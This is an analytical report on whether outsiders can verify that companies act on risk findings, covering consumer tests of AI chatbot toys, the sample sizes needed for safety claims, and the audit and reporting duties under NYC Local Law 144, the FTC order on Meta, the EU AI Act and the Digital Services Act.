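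Keeping a record confidential doesn't guarantee candour, because a company can still leave out a finding it wants to hide. A duty to keep records makes this harder, because a missing assessment then breaches the duty. An outsider can also compare the recorded risks with well-known hazards. If the maker of a talking toy bear hasn't recorded the risk that a child might think the bear loves her, either its assessors did a poor job or someone removed the entry.

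## What can outsiders learn by testing the product?

An outsider who can't see a company's records can still buy its product and test it. A consumer group tested several AI toys in 2025 and again in 2026. Between the tests, two of the makers promised to look into the problems, which made an unplanned before-and-after comparison possible. One of the two toys improved greatly and the other failed again.

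### The tests of 2025

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, publishes a yearly report on dangerous toys. For the 40th edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots. One could not hold an internet connection, so they could fully test only three. Kumma is a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. Grok is a stuffed rocket from Curio, which also makes Gabbo, and is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. Miko 3 is a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen.

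The researchers looked at unsuitable content, features that keep a child playing, privacy and parental controls. To test the content, they asked where to find things such as guns, knives, matches and pills, and brought up sex, drugs and violence. They did this in short exchanges and again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

In short conversations, all three toys tended to dodge mature topics or refer the user to an adult. In longer ones, Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model by default, discussed sex in explicit detail and introduced new sexual ideas. It also said where to find knives, pills and matches. Grok kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, so a long conversation with it was effectively a series of short ones, which made it duller but probably safer.

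The researchers could test some of the parental controls by timing their use of the robot. Miko's app lets paying parents set a daily time limit, which the researchers set to 30 minutes. The robot kept working past the limit because it applied only to part of the phone app. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used the robot for over an hour.

The testers learned much less about privacy. Grok joined in a nearby conversation, which showed them that it listens whenever it is on. But a tester can't check Curio's claim that it keeps no audio just by using the toy. Murray and colleagues could only read the privacy policy and infer that the recordings probably leave the toy before Curio deletes them, since an outside company turns the speech into text.

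### What the method leaves out

The testers were adults who knew what they were looking for. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to bring up the word "kink", as one researcher did. Their tests therefore show what someone can lead a toy to say rather than what a child will usually hear. The toys also answered the same question differently on different occasions. PIRG calls the published answers "simply a sample", and readers cannot calculate a failure rate from selected examples.

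Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, found in its January assessment that 27% of outputs from the toys it tested were not appropriate for children. Some were about self-harm and drugs, although every toy had safeguards around sensitive topics. This figure depends heavily on the questions asked. If the testers asked mostly about dangerous subjects, a child who talks about dinosaurs would hear far fewer inappropriate answers. The figure is more useful for comparing toys tested with the same questions.

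Other testers found different failures. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that NBC News easily got a plush cat from Contixo to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. The Atlanta station WSB-TV found toys that could encourage children to keep secrets from their parents, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*, notes the BBC's finding that a teddy sold in Britain for three-year-olds gave a reply about self-harm that nobody had prompted. This may be the most worrying finding, because leading questions from an adult can't explain it.

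### Two promises and a second round of tests

PIRG published its findings about Kumma on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later for violating its policies, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, announced an internal safety audit, and resumed sales about a week later. In December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer talked about lighting matches or about kink.

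PIRG also tested Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which is marketed for children as young as three, and got sexually explicit answers. In December 2025 a spokesperson told NBC News that Alilo was "conducting a rigorous and detailed review and verification process", according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

For *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published in November, PIRG tested seven toys, including four that it had tested the year before.

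| Toy | Tests in 2025 | Tests in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy's Kumma | Discussed sex explicitly and said where to find knives | Cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones |
| Alilo's bunny | Discussed sex explicitly | Did so again, and said where to find knives and bleach |
| Miko 3 | Sometimes protested when the user wanted to leave | Protested less, and its chatbot could be switched off |
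| Curio's Grok | Listened whenever it was on | Still listened whenever it was on |

The researchers also found new problems. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave them a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. As in 2025, safety filters became less reliable over long conversations, in both the panda and the bunny.

Ropet's robotic pet unexpectedly took photos of a researcher. It took some of them in its "Minor Mode", and one of these was enough to disprove Ropet's claim that the mode prevents the toy from taking new photos.

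### What a retest shows about the company

Kumma's improvement is believable even if PIRG held only a few long conversations with the bear. If it still failed in half of them, the chance of ten in a row without a failure would be about one in a thousand.

The retest doesn't show why the bear improved. FoloToy may have found and fixed the fault during its audit, OpenAI's suspension may have forced the company to add stronger filters, or FoloToy may have switched to a newer, safer model. In 2025 Kumma's owners could choose between several models, and the most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from one made by Mistral, so a change of model could have made a large difference by itself. The reason for the improvement affects how long it will last. A company that knows why its toy failed can test for the same fault after every update. If the toy improved only because the company happened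 to choose a safer model, the next change of model may undo the improvement.

Alilo's case is just as hard to interpret from outside. The company may never have finished its review, or it may have made a change that works in short conversations but fails in long ones. PIRG wrote that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient", which is consistent with both explanations. Either way, a parent who bought the bunny because of the promised review would have been misled.

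One difference between the two companies is that FoloToy had lost access to its supplier's models. When Ars Technica asked about Alilo in December, OpenAI was still investigating whether the company was using its models. A toy maker has a strong reason to fix a product that its supplier can switch off. This is a plausible explanation, but comparing two toys can't establish it.

Suppliers don't seem to check much in advance, either. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes an investigation that PIRG published in March 2026. The major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, and PIRG's researchers built chatbots for teddy bears in 15 minutes. This was also a product test, but it tested the AI companies' controls instead of a toy.

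PIRG could check whether FoloToy had acted because PIRG had made the finding itself, published it, and could repeat the test. Without the 2025 results, a good result in 2026 would not have shown whether FoloToy had fixed Kumma or the bear had never had the problem. Outsiders usually can't tell the difference for risks a company finds in its own assessment, because nobody has published results from before any fix.

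If testers publish their questions, a maker can block the particular words they used and pass the next test with a toy that is hardly any safer. Testers therefore need to keep some questions secret and write new ones each year. They also need to reuse some old questions so they can tell whether a toy has changed.

Companies also quote test results. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) includes a statement from Miko that PIRG's 2026 report named it as the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails, which anyone can check against the report. Miko also says that it beats leading general-purpose AI models on its internal child-safety benchmarks. That is a low standard for a robot meant for five-year-olds, because those models are designed for adults, and an outsider would need the benchmark questions and answers to check the claim.

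### What RoboTed's assessors did and didn't foresee

In 2020, Winfield and Winkle assessed an imaginary toy bear called RoboTed. The toys on sale in 2025 are similar enough to RoboTed that the test results can be compared with Winfield and Winkle's predictions.

| What testers found | Did the 2020 table anticipate it? |
|---|---|
| Miko 3 said it would feel "very sad" if the user went away | Yes, as a child believing that the bear has feelings for her |
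| Miko 3 started a music video when told that the user wanted to play with friends | Yes, as obsessive play |
| Ropet's toy took photos in a mode said to prevent them | Partly, as hacking and the theft of images |
| Some toys offered only 30 free hours a month, so a child's attachment could lead to a subscription | No |
| Kumma and Alilo's bunny said where to find knives | No |
| Kumma and Alilo's bunny discussed sex | No |

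The assessors did well on deception. They had proposed keeping the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings, and a toy that followed this rule could not have told anyone it would be sad. Their privacy rows concerned outsiders who break in or steal. They gave less thought to a toy that records people because its own settings don't work, although their advice to delete personal data immediately would have limited the damage.

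But they didn't list harmful conversation, the hazard that led OpenAI to suspend FoloToy and retailers to remove toys. The omission is easier to understand given the talking toys of the time. Murray and colleagues describe Hello Barbie, a 2015 doll that picked its replies from thousands of lines writers had prepared. The doll could say a bad line only if a writer had put it there. A generative chatbot composes a new reply each time, so even its maker doesn't know everything it might say.

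The assessors might have caught the problem with a structured search. RoboTed tells stories that a child can interrupt with questions. If the assessors had applied the guide word "more" to this function, as Menon and colleagues did with the robot Ari, they might have asked what would happen if the bear answered more questions than a child ought to ask. This is easy to say in hindsight, but it suggests that a team assessing a toy today should look at other people's test results before trusting its own list of risks.

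Talking to a toy bear, however, won't reveal that it can't be repaired, or how a child will feel about it after two years. An assessment can at least raise these questions.

### How many conversations are enough?

If nothing goes wrong in a tester's conversations with a toy, how much that shows about the toy's safety depends on how many conversations there were.

If the toy fails in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any failure rate that would have made their clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

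| Conversations, all clean | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 10% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

(For 10 conversations the table gives the exact answer, because the shortcut is a little too pessimistic for small numbers.)

Ten conversations are thus enough to expose a very bad toy or confirm a big improvement, but ten clean ones are almost useless as proof of safety. Even 300 clean conversations are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a child who had one conversation a day would have a 97% chance of at least one bad conversation within a year. If 10,000 children each had one conversation a day, about 100 of them would have a bad one every day. That rate might be tolerable for clumsy remarks about religion, but not for telling children where to find bleach.

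If one of the 300 conversations had gone wrong, the testers could rule out only failure rates above about 1.6%. To rule out rates above 1%, they would need around 475 conversations in total, with no more failures.

### Long conversations and new models

The rule of three assumes that the tested conversations are like the ones children will have. That assumption fails if children talk to the toy for much longer than testers do. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. Suppose a toy never fails in the first ten minutes but fails in one of every five conversations that last an hour. A tester would see no failures in 300 five-minute conversations, and would learn nothing about how the toy behaves in an hour-long one.

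Testing one toy in 300 conversations of an hour each would take one person seven and a half working weeks, and testing all seven toys in PIRG's 2026 report this way would take about a year. Asking more questions in each conversation only partly makes up for having fewer conversations, because a chatbot that has slipped into an unsuitable subject tends to stay there. As a result, 300 questions spread over 10 conversations are closer to 10 independent trials than to 300. A laboratory could save labour by playing recorded questions to several toys overnight, though it would still have to check the answers.

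The same difficulty applies to the subjects testers cover. Three hundred conversations about dinosaurs do not show what a toy will say about knives. Testers can imitate ordinary children, which gives a fair estimate of how often things go wrong, or they can push the toy towards dangerous subjects, which finds more faults but does not show how often they would occur in ordinary use. A thorough test would do both and report the results separately.

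Results also hold only for the model tested. If owners can choose between four models, the tester needs 300 conversations with each, or 1,200 in all, and has to start again after an update. PIRG's favourable result for Kumma in November 2026 therefore applies only to Kumma as it was that month, and a fault could come back long before the next yearly report.

### Amazon's approval rule

Few parents will read test reports, but shops can act on them. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by 20 November 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG had flagged.

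Removing products one at a time had limits. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) relays a Guardian report about a plush bunny that gave the British group Alliance 4 Children an alarming answer about whether a child can consent to being touched. Amazon removed the listing. The group said another seller was offering the toy 48 hours later, and Amazon then removed it again. On 23 November, more than 150 child-safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found about 50 of these toys on Amazon's American site alone, far more than PIRG had been able to test.

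On 2 December Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must now have its approval in advance. Constantin reports the requirements that are public:

- the toy must offer an experience suitable for children
- the brand must follow privacy laws
- it must get parents' consent where the law requires it
- parents must be able to control their child's activity and data

An outsider could test parts of Amazon's published requirements. PIRG's experiment with Miko's time limit, for example, would show whether parents can really control a child's activity. "Suitable for children" is much vaguer. The requirements don't specify how many conversations a toy must get through, how long they must be, who holds them, or whether a brand must apply again when it changes the model. Amazon may well have detailed internal criteria. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, the American group that co-led the campaign, told Newsweek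 that it "remains unclear" how the approval will work and asked the company to make the process transparent.

A toy's removal from Amazon doesn't mean it did badly in the tests. According to Fairplay, Amazon took down toys from eight brands, including Alilo and GoLabs but also Miko, whose robot PIRG had found improved. This is consistent with a rule requiring approval, which would remove any unapproved brand whether its toys are good or bad. Shoppers won't be able to conclude much from approval either until Amazon explains what it involves.

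Enforcement was also patchy in the first days. WSB-TV found new listings going up as others came down. Some of the new listings were for toys that seemed meant for children but were in adult-toy categories, where they might escape the extra checks. Franz said a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". Outsiders can at least do this kind of checking without special access, because anyone can search the site.

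Walmart told Newsweek that it has controls to block AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. But it had to pull flagged toys in November, so either those controls are new or some toys got past them. According to Fairplay, eBay had not taken similar action by early December.

### California's moratorium

California will go further than any approval scheme by banning the making and sale of certain companion chatbot toys designed for children under 16. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the four-year moratorium in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York has passed a similar law that starts in February. Amazon has said it won't sell the toys in California once the ban takes effect, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

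A ban on sales is much easier to check than a promise of safe conversation. An inspector can try to order a toy to an address in Los Angeles, and one successful delivery is evidence of a breach. Nobody has to hold 300 conversations or argue about what is suitable for a six-year-old. But the ban treats a toy with good safeguards the same as one with none, so until the moratorium ends, a maker gains nothing in California by fixing its product.

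Stopping sales also does little about the toys that families already own. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports a survey in which 15% of parents had bought an AI toy. The groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay asked the companies to warn these families and offer refunds.

Sellers may also try changing the age label. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing an age setting of 16 to 18. If a seller cites that setting, an inspector in California will have to decide what age group a toy, such as a plush bunny with a night light, was designed for.

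## Do laws and required audits make action checkable?

An inspector enforcing California's ban only has to check whether a toy is on sale. Most laws on risky technology allow the product to be sold but require the company to examine it, which gives an inspector much more to check. The table compares four legal designs, two American and two European.

| Legal design | Must the company assess risks? | Must it act on findings? | Who sees what it did? | Has anyone been caught? |
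|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, but only bias by sex and race | No | Nobody has to | State auditors found at least 17 possible breaches where the city had found one |
| The US order on Facebook (2020) | Yes, for every new or changed product | It must record what it decides about mitigation | An assessor and the regulator | The regulator alleged breaches in 2023, which Meta disputes |
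| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, until the remaining risk is acceptable | Mostly the authorities, if they ask | Not yet, because these duties don't apply yet |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, at least once a year | Yes, and it must answer each audit recommendation | Auditors, regulators and the public | The European Commission provisionally faulted Temu's risk assessment in 2025 |

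### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to score or sort applicants for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

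The audit is mostly arithmetic. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. If the tool had advanced only 20 of the women, the employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them. Wright and colleagues point out that the federal agency would usually learn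 of such a ratio only while pursuing a complaint.

The hope was that publicity alone would work, because applicants could avoid biased tools and employers would then have a reason to choose fairer ones. Yearly audits could also show whether a tool had improved, as PIRG's second round of tests did for Kumma. But Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. They knew of no public collection kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and saving copies. One report still disappeared before they had preserved it properly.

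A published ratio can also hide bias. The city lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for blurring the differences between employers. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one firm, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. Each firm has a ratio of 0.5, but in the combined data the tool advances 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1 and shows no disparity.

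Missing data can have a similar effect. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 42 of 100 women and 46 of 100 people who didn't give their sex. The published ratio would be 0.84. If the third group was half men and half women, and 35 of the men and 11 of the women advanced, the true ratio would be 0.62. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once missing data are taken into account.

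The rules also leave auditors to work out for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Most employers lease their tools, and according to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or how the software works. An employer that wants to correct a bad ratio can often only stop using the tool or ask the vendor to change it, and the law places no duty on the vendor.

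### The study of 391 employers

Five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The study can't show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two firms could use identical software, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies decide for themselves whether they meet this definition.

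An employer with no posted audit might therefore have no such tool, have decided that its tool isn't covered, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could measure how many employers had visibly complied, but not how many had broken the law. Assessments missing from Canada's portal are hard to spot for the same reason.

Some employers may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.4 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. An employer with a bad result may therefore prefer to risk the penalty.

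The published results fit this explanation. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the audits they collected, and 96% of them were above 0.8. The tools may treat groups that evenly, or the employers with worse results may have posted nothing. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An industry report found that over 98% of these companies use software to manage applications, though the law may not cover much of that software.

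### The state checks the city

DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find employers who break the law. It received two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025, according to Hoodline (2026). The low number could mean that there was little to complain about, that people rarely know they were rejected by a tool, or that they don't know where to complain.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, tested the last of these by having staff call the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The number of complaints is therefore almost useless as a measure of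 compliance.

The auditors also repeated the city's own checks. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including with the bias auditors' independence and the data they used, though nobody had fully investigated these problems. DCWP had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Neither review covered employers that had posted nothing, who may well be the larger problem.

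The audit, published in December 2025, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised better complaint handling, staff training, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, search for breaches nobody had complained about, or fully investigate all the breaches the auditors had flagged. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is weak because the agency had missed most of the calls and mostly looked only when someone complained.

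The city did, however, publicly respond to an auditor's recommendations, and the state can check in two years whether calls about hiring tools are being routed correctly. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes a poor ratio doesn't have to say whether it plans to do anything about it.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. A more active agency could get more audits published, but it couldn't use Local Law 144 to make anyone fix a biased tool unless the city changed the law. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, concludes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

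### Facebook's privacy reviews

The second design applies to one company, Facebook (now Meta). In 2020 it accepted an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after earlier breaches of its privacy promises, and paid a $5 billion penalty. The order requires a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch. According to JD Supra, Facebook must also document its decisions about how to reduce the risks, and an independent assessor evaluates the whole programme.

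As written, such an order covers much more than the New York law. If RoboTed's maker were under one, it would have to write down before launch what it had decided about a child's recordings, and the assessor could ask to see that record. The assessor works inside the company, uses records that a buyer never sees, and reports every two years.

Meta hired the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor. In July 2021 Protiviti reported "gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme (Insurance Journal, 2023). In May 2023 the FTC used this report to accuse Meta of breaching the order, and said the deficiencies posed a substantial risk to the public. Meta called the action baseless and said it had spent "vast resources" on an industry-leading programme.

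Outsiders can't tell who was right, or check whether Meta has fixed the problems, because the FTC redacted so much of its published accusations. Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) notes that the redactions leave the programme's gaps and weaknesses unclear. A letter from Fairplay and other campaign groups quotes an unredacted statement that fixing the programme would take "substantial additional work". That could mean anything from rewriting some forms to rebuilding Facebook's systems for handling data.

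The age of the evidence is also a problem. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposed the FTC's action, points out that the 2021 report was only the first in a series and that another was due in summer 2023. This objection is fair, because a company can fix a lot in two years. The second report could have shown whether the company had fixed the problems, if the public had been able to compare it with the first.

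The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of children and teenagers, and to bar it from releasing any new or modified product until an assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors’ Data* (2023) objects that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" at Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Blocking releases would give Meta a strong reason to close gaps quickly, but one unresolved weakness could hold up hundreds of unrelated changes, including ones that make users safer. The assessor would also be under great pressure to call a weakness immaterial.

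The dispute has moved slowly. The FTC's case page (2025) lists Meta's written responses and Commission orders from January and March 2024, when the assessor's report was already more than two years old.

### Automating the reviews

Meanwhile Meta changed how it does the reviews. Internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR showed that it planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*).

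Previously, human risk assessors had to approve a change to Facebook or Instagram before it could reach all users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks for feedback.

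Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. But the documents showed that the company was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company judges them on other things, such as how fast they launch products. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could cut duplicated work with human oversight.

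In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team. According to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), AI would now review low-risk updates, with people auditing them later, and people would still review high-risk or novel products. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes an internal memo in which Michel Protti, the executive in charge, wrote that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Outsiders have no figures to compare automated review with human review. Protti may be right, since tired reviewers with a long queue make mistakes too, and software at least applies the same rules every time.

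The later audits are useful, though they can't replace a review before launch. Suppose Meta makes 9,000 automated decisions a year, 90 of them miss a serious risk, and staff recheck a random 5%. They would look at 450 decisions and catch four or five of the 90 mistakes. The other 85 or so would stay in products that people are already using. The sample would still tell Meta that roughly 1% of the decisions were wrong, and if the mistakes had a common cause, the company could correct it and search for the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

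The new process also makes the product team, which wants to launch, responsible for confirming that it has carried out the measures. It is up to the assessor and the FTC to judge whether this satisfies the 2020 order, and the public may again see only a redacted version of their answer.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to thousands of companies and imposes a much stronger duty to reduce risks than the New York law does. Its main obligations cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes on a fixed list, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding on welfare benefits, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and some toys.

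Article 9 requires the maker to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The maker must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, though an authority may disagree with that judgement. Where technically feasible, it should remove or reduce a risk through design before it relies on warnings. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and consider whether the system could harm children. A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.4 would be hard to defend under this article, whereas in New York its owner only has to publish the number.

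Article 27 also requires some organisations that use these systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if things go wrong. They must then send the results to the authorities. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. These rules would have applied to Amsterdam's use of Smart Check, but they would not apply to a private company that buys a hiring tool, even though applicants may lose more from a biased tool than from a mispriced insurance policy.

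Article 43 sets out who checks that a system meets the requirements. For most uses on the list, including hiring, the maker alone examines its quality management and technical documentation and then declares that the system conforms. Systems that identify people from their faces or bodies need an outside examination unless the maker has fully applied recognised standards. AI in a regulated product goes through the checks in that product's own law, so a high-risk talking toy would follow the toy rules described earlier.

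Self-checking is cheaper and faster, and the maker knows the system best. The maker must also keep the documentation for ten years and give it to an authority on request. In principle, an official could use it to follow a single finding from the risk analysis to the test that showed the measure worked, but a job applicant or a parent has no general right to read it. Makers can also decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. They must document their reasons, so an authority can at least challenge the decision, whereas in New York no outsider can easily do so.

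None of this has had a real test yet. The high-risk rules for uses on the list were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

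- 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, such as hiring tools
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms that the second date applies to AI toys. So two years after the hiring law's first results, Europe still has no comparable results. The delay gives makers and standards bodies more time to prepare, but it also lets any company that would act only when the law requires it wait another 16 months before addressing bias in a hiring tool.

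Another amendment may help with the kind of missing data that weakened New York's audits. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amending law extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Such data can be necessary, as in Amsterdam, which could check Smart Check for bias only because its records included nationality and sex.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is the only one of the four that requires a company to publish its response to its auditor. These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Amazon's shop. A toy company like Curio is far too small, though the shops that sell its toys may be covered.

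Article 34 requires a platform to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks its service creates. These include illegal products, harm to children, and damage to physical and mental well-being, so the scope is close to that of an ethical risk assessment. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Under Article 37, an independent auditor examines the platform every year, at the platform's expense, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

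The platform has one month to respond with an audit implementation report stating how it will carry out each recommendation. If it refuses one, it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures it has taken to deal with the breach. Within three months of receiving the audit, it must publish the risk assessment, the measures, the audit and its response. It can remove confidential information from the public versions, but regulators receive the full versions.

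To see what a reader could learn from these documents, suppose a large marketplace removes unsafe toys that then return under a different seller's name, as happened on Amazon with a talking bunny.

| Date | Document | What it contains | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Risk assessment | Removed toys may return, so software compares the photos in new listings | By November 2027 |
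| August 2027 | Audit report | The software misses toys with new photos, so the marketplace should run monthly test listings within six months | By November 2027 |
| September 2027 | Implementation report | The marketplace accepts, but will test every three months because monthly tests cost too much | By November 2027 |
| August 2028 | Next audit report | The tests took place, and the software now catches 80 of 100 returning toys | By November 2028 |

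By the end, a parent could follow the risk from its discovery to a measured result. Under Local Law 144, the parent would have seen only the first number, and under the FTC order, all of it might have stayed confidential. But the public would have to wait up to 27 months from the first document to the last, and thousands of families could buy a returning toy in that time.

The sequence could also go less well. The implementation report contains the company's own promises, which no auditor has checked before publication. The next auditor might confirm only that the marketplace ran its tests, not whether fewer toys reappeared. The recommendation would then count as carried out even if the software still missed half of them. A platform could also black out the figure of 80, arguing that sellers might use it to evade detection, which would sometimes be a good reason. The platform also chooses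 its auditor, who may hope to be hired again, although the law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long one firm can stay.

An auditor also has to judge what "reasonable, proportionate and effective" means for a service with no close equivalent. Two auditors could easily disagree, as the psychiatrists rating chatbot replies did. A clean opinion produces no recommendations and therefore no implementation report, so a platform may have no report simply because its auditor was lenient.

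Regulators can check an assessment against the product. In July 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that the marketplace Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. The Commission considered that Temu's assessment relied on general information about the industry and too little on its own shop. Test shoppers had found that customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys. The finding was provisional and Temu had the right to reply, but the method is a good one, because officials could see from the assessment which risk Temu thought it had under control and then check by test shopping.

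The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. A fine for ignoring an auditor's recommendation would be a better test of whether the Commission enforces the sequence in the table.

### What the public gets, and what it costs

The Digital Services Act gives the public the most evidence that a company acted on a finding, because readers can see both the recommendation and the reply. The assessor under the FTC order may well see better evidence, since Facebook must document its decisions for every product, but others see little of it. The AI Act should produce good evidence for officials from 2027, if they have the staff to ask for it. New York's law gives the public numbers in a standard form, which the other three mostly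 don't, but no information about what happened next.

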